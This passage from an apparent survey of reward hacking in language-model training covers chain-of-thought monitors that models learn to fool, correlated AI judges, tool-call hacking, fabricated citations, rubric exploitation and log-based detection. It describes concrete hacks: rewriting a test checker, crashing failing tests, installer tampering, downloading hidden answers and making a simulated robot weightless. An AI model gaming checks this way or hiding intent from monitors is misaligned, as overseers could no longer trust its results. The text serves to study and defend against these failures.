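Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, used loopholes that left honest work possible, and compared training with and without a penalty on the reasoning. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks:

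- Programming problems, where the reward depended on two visible tests and a third, hidden test revealed hardcoding.
- Difficult mathematics problems, where the grader also accepted any negative number.
- Translation of mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, where the grader checked only that the result compiled.

With no penalty on the reasoning, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the loophole.

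Rewarding reasoning that the monitor judged honest made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. In the programming task, hacking declined for about 400 of the 1,500 training steps, then returned once the model had learned to fool the monitor. In the other two, hacking still grew, but more slowly than it did without the monitor. The researchers had made the hacks easy to find, with examples of test-hacking code for the programming task and hints in the mathematics prompts, so the experiments show what happens after a model discovers a hack.

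The deceptive reasoning was also easy to read. Another model scored the final reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility, and every average was above 3.9. On the mathematics task, the monitor reward made the monitor less accurate, but it also raised the score for how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer, from 2.1 to 3.3. The scoring method came from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which warns that the method does not cover a model that plans a safe response and then produces a harmful one.

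### Spillover from penalties on the output

A penalty that applies only to the output can still affect the reasoning. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, call this feedback spillover. Suppose a developer penalises the invoice agent whenever its final summary mentions changing the tests. The same weights produce the summary and the reasoning, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. Reasoning that never mentions the tests also makes a summary that avoids the penalty more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning.

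Drori and colleagues tried two remedies. One, proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses separate models for the reasoning and the output. The other applies each reward only to the part of the text it concerns. In two of three settings, the remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor without reducing task performance. Zhou and Tao cite 2026 work by Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, who found that training on outputs alone can lead to obfuscated reasoning even on tasks the model did not see in training.

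### The case for leaving reasoning alone

Baker and colleagues advise developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure to a model's reasoning, even if this makes the model somewhat less capable or more expensive to run, a trade-off they call the monitorability tax. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about their paper, called training on the reasoning "The Most Forbidden Technique". Korbak, Balesni and a broad group of colleagues (2025) take a milder position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They warn that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

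Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning can reduce the number of hacks while increasing the number that go undetected. Suppose an agent trained without the penalty cheats in 400 of 1,000 attempts and the monitor flags 95% of them. If the developer discards the flagged attempts, 20 hacks remain. Now suppose the penalty halves the cheating to 200 attempts, but the monitor flags only 2% of them. Then 196 hacks remain, almost ten times as many as without the penalty.

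The drawback of keeping a monitor out of the reward is that training does not correct even the hacks the model openly announces. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the unpenalised agent cheated so often by the middle of training that it frequently produced no acceptable solution in 32 tries.

The developer therefore has to correct the behaviour in some other way. The cleanest is to repair the environment, as OpenAI did with its two widespread hacks. The developer can also penalise the action instead of the description, though this has risks, which "Training on the hacks a check catches" discusses. Developers have other reasons to train on reasoning, and they can achieve some of those goals without it. For example, a company that wants its users to see only polite and harmless reasoning can have a separate model write a summary. A company that wants to shorten the reasoning to save money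 has no such alternative.

Early in Baker and colleagues' experiment, the penalised agent did more honest work without cheating more. A developer who stopped training then would have a better model. But knowing when to stop requires a measure of cheating that doesn't depend on the monitor, and a developer who has one could use it to find and fix the loopholes directly.

The advice is also less useful if unpenalised reasoning stops being informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening.

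### Rewarding informative reasoning

Some researchers reply that developers should train on the reasoning, but reward it for being informative rather than for looking innocent. Yan and Hewitt run the training once, then give a language model a sample of outputs with their rewards and ask it to describe what earns a high reward. They then train again from the start, adding the description to half the prompts, so that the model being trained learns to mention in its reasoning what is actually rewarded. The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85%.

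The average hacking rate fell only from 87% to 79%, because the method makes hacks visible but leaves the faulty reward in place. It also caused false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the comparison task. The descriptions themselves may be the method's most useful product. According to one, the reward favoured code that would fail at least one valid test, and a developer who read that could correct the reward.

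Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that needs no description of the hack. It is based on I(O; Z | X), the mutual information between the output O and the reasoning Z, given the prompt X. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is zero if reading the reasoning doesn't help you predict the output once you know the prompt.

Write Y for whether the output is a hack. Reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most

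√(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

If the reasoning carries 0.02 units of information about hacking (measured with natural logarithms), the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Training cannot target I(Y; Z | X) directly without labels for hacks, so the researchers reward the larger quantity:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The last term covers everything else the reasoning reveals about the output, such as variable names, so the reward can rise without hacks becoming easier to detect.

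To estimate the information in one attempt, the method compares how likely its output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning of each attempt in the group:

Î = log π(o | z, x) − log(average of π(o | zₖ, x) over the group)

The table applies this to an attempt that rewrites `verify`, in a group of four. The probabilities are invented.

| Reasoning in the group | Probability of the hack after its own reasoning | Average over the group | Î |
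|---|---|---|---|
| All four sound equally honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the hacking attempt states the plan | 0.9 | (0.9 + 3 × 0.1)/4 = 0.3 | 1.1 |
| All four state the plan and hack identically | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The reward favours the open hack over the hidden one, as intended. But once every attempt uses the same hack, being open about it brings no reward, so the method should work best before one hack becomes dominant. The same property may help discourage hacking, because a standard trick that works regardless of the reasoning receives little of this reward.

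Anwar and colleagues added the new reward while keeping the pressure from the monitor. The programming model unlearned its hack, the mathematics model never developed one, and the Lean model hacked less but did not stop. On the programming and mathematics tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the researchers used the true labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict.

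A model could exploit this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science questions. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its reasoning traces contained the answer at least twice. When the model was told in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55.1% did. Another model judged that only about 1% of attempts deliberately tried to exploit the grader, and the researchers conclude that the effect on the reward was small. Still, the information estimate was about a quarter higher with that prompt, so copying may have raised the reward slightly.

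Copying the answer into the reasoning would not hide a hack, but it would give a monitor no information beyond what is in the output. The monitor would then lose the benefit of reading the reasoning, which raised the recall of OpenAI's monitor from 60% to 95%.

It would be worse if the model reasoned in a private code. The estimate uses the trained model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model can interpret earns as much reward as plain English. Anwar and colleagues found that such codes did not generally develop in their experiments, but they acknowledge that the reward does not rule them out.

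## Requiring several sources of evidence

An agent's written reasoning is one piece of evidence about how it earned its reward. A developer can require several pieces of evidence and give the reward only when they agree. The developer can make the agent support each claim with several sources or tool results, such as three web pages that give the same date, or can grade the agent's work with several judges, tests or criteria. Both methods assume that the pieces of evidence will rarely all be wrong together.

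### What independence is worth

Two sources err independently if learning that one is wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. The chance that all of them are wrong is then the product of their error rates. Suppose three graders each accept 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept a bad answer with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of the time.

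Now suppose that eight of those ten percentage points have a shared cause, such as a false claim that all three graders learned from the same texts. Together, the three graders then accept about 8% of bad answers, compared with 10% for one grader alone and 0.1% for three independent graders. A fourth grader with the same false belief would make almost no difference.

Requiring several graders to agree also means rejecting more good answers. If each of three graders independently rejects 10% of good answers, at least one grader will reject about 27% of them (1 − 0.9³).

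In practice, AI judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli converted the overlap between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

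Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The three graders with the shared false belief are worth about 1.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge clearly beat the panel. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a developer doesn't know in advance which judge will be best. The sample also included many pairs on which people disagreed strongly. But adding more judges would not have helped much, because at a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number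 would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of data labelling for online shops, estimated that its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a panel can be worthwhile, but most of the benefit comes from adding new model families rather than new prompts for the same model.

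### How search finds shared mistakes

These correlations describe fixed sets of items, but a policy in training searches for answers that score well, so it can find the rare ones that every grader misjudges. The table gives the chance that at least one answer gets past all three graders when a task is so hard that every answer the policy writes is bad.

| Answers tried | Independent graders | Graders with a shared cause of error |
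|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 56.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

Independent graders make a successful hack 80 times rarer, but a long enough search still finds one. Training then makes the successful answer more likely, so later attempts are no longer random draws. A policy can also combine tricks in one answer, for example by flattering one judge and using keywords that another scores highly. The graders' errors may be independent on ordinary answers but coincide on answers that the policy has learned to write.

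Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of the danger survives averaging. They treat each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. If the errors of J judges have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error in their average score has variance

v = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Adding judges shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second approaches ρσ². If a developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the average score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most

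√(2v · log K)

on average, provided that large errors are no more common than in a bell curve and the judges have no overall bias on that question. With nine judges, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.4, this limit is 1.5 for ten answers and 2.5 for a thousand. With independent judges it would be 0.7 and 1.2.

Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement between judges, which developers sometimes treat as a warning sign, cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel.

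In the experiment, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging all five judges' scores led to a correct choice for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could be due to chance. The panel did reliably better than the average single judge, by about three percentage points. But the 32 answers included a correct one for nearly 37% of the problems, so the panel usually failed to choose a correct answer when one was available. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest, did no better than averaging.

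### Research agents that ignore their sources

An agent that has to support its own claims also chooses the evidence for them. Research agents answer questions by searching the web, opening pages and querying databases. Their training usually rewards correct final answers and properly formatted tool calls, and an agent can produce both without using anything the tools return. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*.

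The researchers retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search, which returns titles and short snippets, and only 3.2% to the tool that reads pages. In another test, they replaced a tool's output with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and went on to the next step.

Their remedy first gives every retrieved passage an ID. After each tool call, the agent must declare whether the results were helpful and, if they were, cite the passages it will use. The step receives a reward of +1 if the declaration is consistent and the cited IDs exist, and −1 otherwise.

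A second reward tests whether the declaration depends on the text. Let q be the probability that the agent calls the results helpful. If it has called them helpful, the researchers replace the cited passages with unrelated text and measure the new probability, q′. The reward is

q − q′

An agent whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 receives a reward of 0.7, and one that ignores the text receives 0. If the agent has rated the results unhelpful, the researchers instead insert a relevant-looking passage written by a language model and reward a rise in the probability.

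The last reward is for the answer. Early in training, it depends mostly on a judge model's rating of how well the cited passages support the answer. As the agent becomes more accurate, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

With these rewards, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets. It scored 68.3 against 61.2 for overlap with the reference answers on one of the two sets used in training, and 29.0 against 23.0 on a set it had not trained on. It also spread its calls more evenly across the tools. When a tool returned only the word "content", it wrote that the result was unhelpful and tried another tool.

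This is good evidence that the rewards changed how the agent used its tools. However, Ma and colleagues did not test whether an agent can learn to exploit the new rewards, and there are several openings:

- The ID check accepts any passage that exists, including one that has nothing to do with the claim.
- The replacement test measures the agent's declaration, not its later reasoning. An agent could correctly recognise relevant text, cite it and then answer from memory.
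- The inserted passage has to look relevant but doesn't have to be true, so the test can reward an agent for trusting a plausible fabrication.

Separate IDs also do not make sources independent. Three news articles that repeat one press release have three IDs and the same mistake.

An agent that selects its own evidence can also leave out evidence against it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes SmartSnap, a method that trains screen-operating agents to capture selected screenshots as proof of success, so a small judge can check a few images instead of the whole trajectory. In the invoice example, an agent could submit a screenshot of forty passing tests and omit the edit to `verify`.

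### Invented citations

Asking a model for more sources can also lead it to make them up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 open models. Three were base models, trained only to predict text. The other nine were versions of them that developers had trained further to follow instructions and satisfy raters. One prompt asked only the question, and another also asked for at least two citations.

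| Models | Answers with a false citation, plain question | Answers with a false citation, citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Further trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

These are estimates from a statistical model, and they also count real works cited for claims they don't support. The low figures for base models don't show that those models are careful, because they rarely cited anything. Longer answers don't explain the rise in the trained models, because a request for a long answer that did not mention sources produced far fewer false citations.

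Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that rated answers by the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. So a reward like this would encourage models to invent citations. But Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The models may have been following the instruction to cite something, and the study did not change any reward during training. The largest model in the main experiment had 70 billion parameters, so newer commercial systems may behave differently.

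A developer can limit rewards to citations that exist, but even existence is hard to check. Naboulsi's automatic search of five databases agreed with a person's labels on only 46% of a sample, and a language model with web access had to review the doubtful cases. Telling the model that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation may be an easier remedy. About 32% of answers contained citations under that prompt, compared with 67% when the prompt requested citations.

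### Averaging several reward models

When developers do the grading, they can choose the evidence themselves. The oldest version of this defence replaces a single reward model with an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. Thomas Coste and colleagues, and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, tested the idea in 2023. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, ensembles often reduced the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured in 2022. Eisenstein's team found that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before learning to score answers than when the differences arose only during that last stage. The policy could still exploit mistakes that every member shared.

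In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared their method with several others, including an ensemble. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems in which it could see the tests. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the model gamed the tests, for example by hardcoding outputs.

| Training | Attempts that gamed the tests |
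|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 43.7% |
| With an ensemble of reward models | 40.6% |
| With a trained auditor | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues trained an auditor, a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and lowers the reward when it detects a likely exploit. They trained it against a second policy that was trying to evade it. They also tested an ensemble method, which looks for exploits where several reward models disagree. The ensemble did little better than a KL penalty and worse than the auditor. They think it did worse because the reward models had the same biases from their training data and so did not disagree about the exploits.

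*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used an ensemble of four language models from different developers, including the policy's own starting model. Each model read a solution to a school mathematics problem and was asked whether to approve it. The reward was the models' average log-probability of answering "Yes". Accuracy improved at first but declined with longer training, while the reward kept rising. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, which could make the failure harder to notice.

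### Panels of AI judges

Larger judges that reason before giving a verdict make fewer mistakes, but they can still share mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reasoning judges produced much better policies than simpler judges. Given enough training, however, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model discovered patterns that fooled stronger judges such as GPT-4.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, describes outputs from such training that also fooled the more trusted "gold" judge the researchers used to measure true quality. These outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A judge may therefore not be an independent check on the reward, even if it isn't used to calculate it.

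Judges can also share errors that penalise good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse to answer, and that combining several judges in a jury does not remove the problem.

Asking one judge repeatedly gives even less independence than asking several. ZeroGUI, another method in the survey of screen-operating agents, queries a model several times about the same screenshots and counts the task as successful only if the verdicts are unanimous. This sharply reduces false approvals, many of which come from random variation between readings, but a false approval would still get through if the judge made the same mistake every time.

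### Rubrics that reward longer answers

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "mentions the main side effects". A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Developers use rubrics where no exact test exists. Splitting quality into many criteria might seem to make the reward harder to exploit, since an answer must meet them all to get full marks.

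Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. The weak judge GPT-4o-mini applied the rubric in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the results but never influenced the reward.

At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

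Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for meeting only half of a criterion, for claims that were not in the answer, or for merely addressing the right general topic. A second judge would not reliably correct these errors, because it would tend to make them too.

The panel also exposed a problem with the rubrics themselves. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel used the rubrics and preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

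About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% penalised errors or other faults. The policy could therefore raise its score by adding more facts and disclaimers. A panel that applies such a rubric perfectly will still approve a bloated answer, because every judge follows the same incomplete rubric.

AI judges made these comparisons, and their preference for the original answers may reflect their own biases. Their verdicts on individual criteria agreed with those of human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each main setting only once.

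Not every rubric-trained policy fails this way. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a policy whose answers also improved according to two judges that used no rubric and took no part in training. The two judges disagreed on about 12% of items, which the paper treats as a sign that they scored independently, but Afrin and Shihab's proof shows that such disagreement cannot rule out a shared error. The policy also improved at document retrieval, which is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the answer.

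### How quickly a policy finds a judge's bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a policy would start exploiting them. The judge gave half a point to any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. The researchers tested each of the four biases on two datasets, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting after 68 to 478 training steps.

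The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On an instruction-following dataset, it began exploiting the preferred words after 116 steps, but took 478 steps to exploit self-praise, which was initially more common in bad answers. The researchers suspect that the two runs without hacking avoided it because the policy rarely produced the rewarded feature, so training had little to reinforce. A panel whose members have different biases might delay hacking in the same way, if answers that exploit several biases at once are rare.

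Another way to slow reward hacking is to keep changing the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the usual decline with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On medical questions, the score from the training judge climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The researchers then removed a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a given question.

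Removing some of the rubric's criteria reduced the decline but did not stop it. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, 18.0 points with about 30% of the criteria removed, and 16.4 points with about half removed. The policy's best scores hardly changed, so the method mainly helps when a developer trains for too long.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method for the same reason that correlated judges weaken a panel. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and the developer drops each with probability 0.5, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's score further.

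### Combining rewards and penalties

A composite reward combines different kinds of evidence in one score. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained small models on multiple-choice medical questions, asking them to write their reasoning in one marked section and their answer in another. Some models skipped the reasoning and stated the answer straight away, or wrote their reasoning outside the marked section. The researchers added a penalty for each:

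R = 1.0 · correctness − 0.5 · answer without reasoning − 0.3 · text in the wrong place

For a Qwen model, the hacking rate fell from 23% to 5% on familiar kinds of question and from 45% to 20% on questions from another dataset. For a Llama model, it fell from 11% to 6% on familiar kinds of question but rose from 32% to 36% on those from the other dataset. Each test used only 200 questions, so the Llama increase may be due to chance. The researchers also measured hacking with the same rules they used to penalise it during training, so a model that had found a new way to skip the reasoning would have counted as improved.

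How a developer combines the scores also matters. Suppose the invoice agent earns 1 point for passing the tests and up to 0.5 points depending on how thorough a judge finds its report. The developer can add the two scores, or count the report score only if the tests pass.

| Attempt | Tests | Report | Scores added | Report counts only if tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair, short report | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
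| Failed repair, impressive report | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hardcoded answers, impressive report | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Adding the scores rewards the agent for writing an impressive report about a failure. The conditional rule prevents this, and *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar rule for search agents. A judge scores their trajectories against a rubric that covers factual grounding and how the evidence connects, but the score counts only if the final answer is correct, so well-cited wrong answers earn no credit. This relies on a trustworthy answer check, and the hardcoded attempt scores highest under both rules in the table.

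### When another source helps

Adding a source helps most when it makes different mistakes from the existing ones. The three graders together accept 8% of bad answers because of a shared false belief, and adding a fourth grader with the same belief would leave that figure at 8%. Adding a hidden test that wrongly passes 30% of bad answers for unrelated reasons would lower it to 0.08 × 0.3, or 2.4%, even though the test is three times as likely to err as any of the graders. Afrin and Shihab likewise recommend combining evidence from different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a judge, instead of two closely related language models.

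The training runs described earlier support requiring several sources of evidence. A small share of verified answers helped Cheng and colleagues keep training on step scores stable, and a hidden test exposed hardcoding that Anwar and colleagues' monitor missed. Hidden tests added little to a good judge in Gabor and colleagues' study, but their agents had not trained against the judge. Hidden tests are likely to help more once a policy has learned what the judge will accept.

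The agent must also be unable to read or change the new source. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early benchmark runs in which agents could read the answers because they had access to files containing the results of previous evaluations. In the same project, an automatic prompt optimiser exploited a judge's bias towards certain keywords by packing every explanation with them. Blocking access to the files would have stopped the agents from reading the answers, but it would not have stopped the optimiser, which needed only the judge's scores.

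For the invoice program, the developer could usefully combine hidden tests on another machine with a record of file changes that the agent cannot write to. (Falsified logs are covered in "What a tool log can and cannot show".) If the hidden tests count towards the reward, the developer should also generate new invoices for each attempt. If the invoices stayed the same, the policy could gradually learn the expected totals from which attempts succeed, even without seeing the tests.

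## What a tool log can and cannot show

A hidden test can establish that a program works, and a tool log records how the agent produced it. Developers therefore use logs to catch hacks that pass every test. But a log can leave out what the agent's commands changed and what the grader later read, which limits what any reader can conclude from it.

### Agent, host and grader

An attempt at the invoice program can leave records from three sources. The agent writes its reasoning and a final report. The host machine, which runs the agent's commands, keeps the tool log and sometimes a list of changed files and network connections. The grader can record which files it read, which rules it applied and what it decided.

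*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that logs should include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because inconsistent judges and rigid matching rules can produce a misleading score even when the agent's behaviour is clear. Identifying reward hacking also requires the full instructions the agent received, which can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider may each supply part of them. If the developer had allowed the invoice agent to update old tests, a log without that instruction would make a permitted edit look like tampering.

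### Three ways to fool `verify`

Suppose three agents fail to repair the discount calculation, and each finds a different way to make `verify` return true. All three report that they fixed the bug and that all forty tests pass.

| Hack | What the tool log contains | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites `verify` | An edit to the file that contains `verify` | Nothing |
| Makes the program crash on the three invoices it gets wrong | An edit to the discount code, then forty passing tests | The source of `verify`, which counts a crashed test as passed |
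| Installs a package whose installer replaces `verify` | An installation command and a success message | The host's list of changed files |

The log shows the rewriting and every action behind the crashes, but the edit behind the crashes looks like clumsy programming to anyone who doesn't know how `verify` treats a crash. The log doesn't show the installer replacing the file, because the agent only asked for an installation.

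Real agents have done similar things. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in the task's public repository, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. The resulting file was correct, so the grader gave it full marks, but the log recorded the download. Another agent, asked to prove a theorem in the formal language Lean, submitted a file that switched off a check the grader relied on. The log contained that setting too, but a reader had to know how the grader worked to see why it mattered.

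In a robotics task, an agent had to compute movements for a two-legged robot. It submitted a program that would make the simulated robot almost weightless when the grader ran it, so that nearly any movement could pass. The agent never edited the robot's file during the attempt, and the change would happen only after the log had ended, so a search of the log for forbidden edits would find nothing. A reader could still catch the hack by studying the program's text, which was in the log, along with a revision that fixed the tampering code and left the movements unchanged.

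Zheng and colleagues examined six standard ways of isolating an agent from its grader, and none of them removed hacks that depend on the grader counting a failure as a success.

### What BenchShield added to the trajectory

BenchShield, published in September 2026, uses evidence from the machines that run a benchmark to judge whether an agent cheated. To test it, Zheng and colleagues drew 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, and three annotators reviewed each one. They found reward hacking in 314. The collection includes hacks that researchers had deliberately elicited, so this rate is not typical. Agents usually did honest work before they cheated. The median first attempt at a hack came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success at 76%, so a reviewer who skims the beginning and end of a log can easily miss both.

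The researchers also tested what a model could detect from the trajectory alone. They gave Claude Opus 5 the task description, the trajectory and the benchmark's result, and asked it three times whether the agent had hacked the reward. Its average accuracy was 36.4%. When they took the majority of its three answers, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

The paper describes the sample as 40 hacking and non-hacking trajectories from 26 tasks. The error rates correspond to whole numbers of trajectories only if there were 40 of each kind, in which case the model missed 26 hacking trajectories and wrongly flagged 25 non-hacking ones. Guessing would then have been right half the time, and reversing all the model's answers would have scored about 64%.

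Zheng and colleagues conclude that the trajectory does not contain enough information for reliable detection. But a model with no useful information should score about 50%, so a lower score suggests that something in this sample misled it. Perhaps many of the hacks looked innocent and many of the honest runs looked suspicious. The model and the annotators may also have defined hacking differently, because benchmarks differ on whether a failed or abandoned hack counts. The figure is therefore a poor guide to trajectories in general. In OpenAI's training run, for example, GPT-4o caught 95% of the instances of two simple hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and actions.

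The annotators had more to go on than the model did, and each source answered a different question:

- The transcript contains what the agent attempted.
- The grader's source reveals which attempts could affect the score.
- The record of the outcome reveals whether an attempt reached the reward.
- The configuration of the environment reveals whether the opportunity existed.

An attempted hack can look the same in the log whether or not it worked. If the invoice agent edits a spare copy of `verify` that the grader never runs, the log contains much the same edit as in a successful hack. The annotators met many such attempts, in which the agent relied on some feature of its workspace that the grader ignored. They could tell whether these attempts had worked only because the grader's output and the reward records were still available. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting suspected hacks separately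 for successful and failed runs, since hacks that nearly always fail do little to inflate a benchmark score.

BenchShield combines the agent's actions with a record of which files reached the grader and where the reward came from, and with an analysis of the task's files for loopholes. It sends unclear evidence to a team of AI auditors. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs. The honest runs without a loophole were the benchmarks' own reference solutions, and the hacks were replayed from recordings.

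| Type of run | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no loophole | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, loophole available | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Hack | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield was right in 96% of the cases where it gave a verdict, or 84% if a missing verdict counts as a failure. It never certified a hack as a clean run. In its two errors on hacks, its verdict was that a loophole existed but the agent had not used it.

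The contrast between 96% and 36.4% exaggerates the value of the added records. The two tests used different runs, the model working from the trajectory could not decline to answer, and BenchShield had several auditors and an analysis of the task as well as more evidence. The results support giving a reviewer evidence from the grader's side, but they don't show how much that evidence contributes on its own.

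### Final report, host log and state changes

Kezendirane (November 2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, varied the evidence more directly. An agent had to match customer orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The agent could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. A hidden program replayed each run to determine what had really happened.

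Monitors judged the runs using up to three sets of evidence. The smallest set contained the task and the agent's final report. The second added the host's complete log of actions and results. The largest added state changes that a program had computed from the log, such as which of the removed orders belonged to the task.

An agent's report can reveal little about what the agent did. In three scripted runs, the agent scored 1.0 but had correctly finished only half of the orders. One agent had made honest mistakes, one had marked untouched orders complete, and one had removed them from its list. The honest agent's report overstated its accuracy, while the report of the agent that removed orders was literally true, so a monitor that trusted accurate reports would have suspected the honest agent instead of the one that removed orders. Kezendirane gives no detection scores for monitors that saw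 only the report, so the case for adding the host log rests on examples like these and not on a measured improvement in detection.

The study measured the effect of adding state changes. The next table covers 60 runs by a small Llama agent, including 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. One prompt named the two ways of cheating, and the other defined cheating as anything that raised the score without real progress.

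| Monitor and prompt | Cheats caught, host log | Honest failures flagged, host log | Cheats caught, state changes added | Honest failures flagged, state changes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, named cheats | 10 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, named cheats | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, general definition | 11 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

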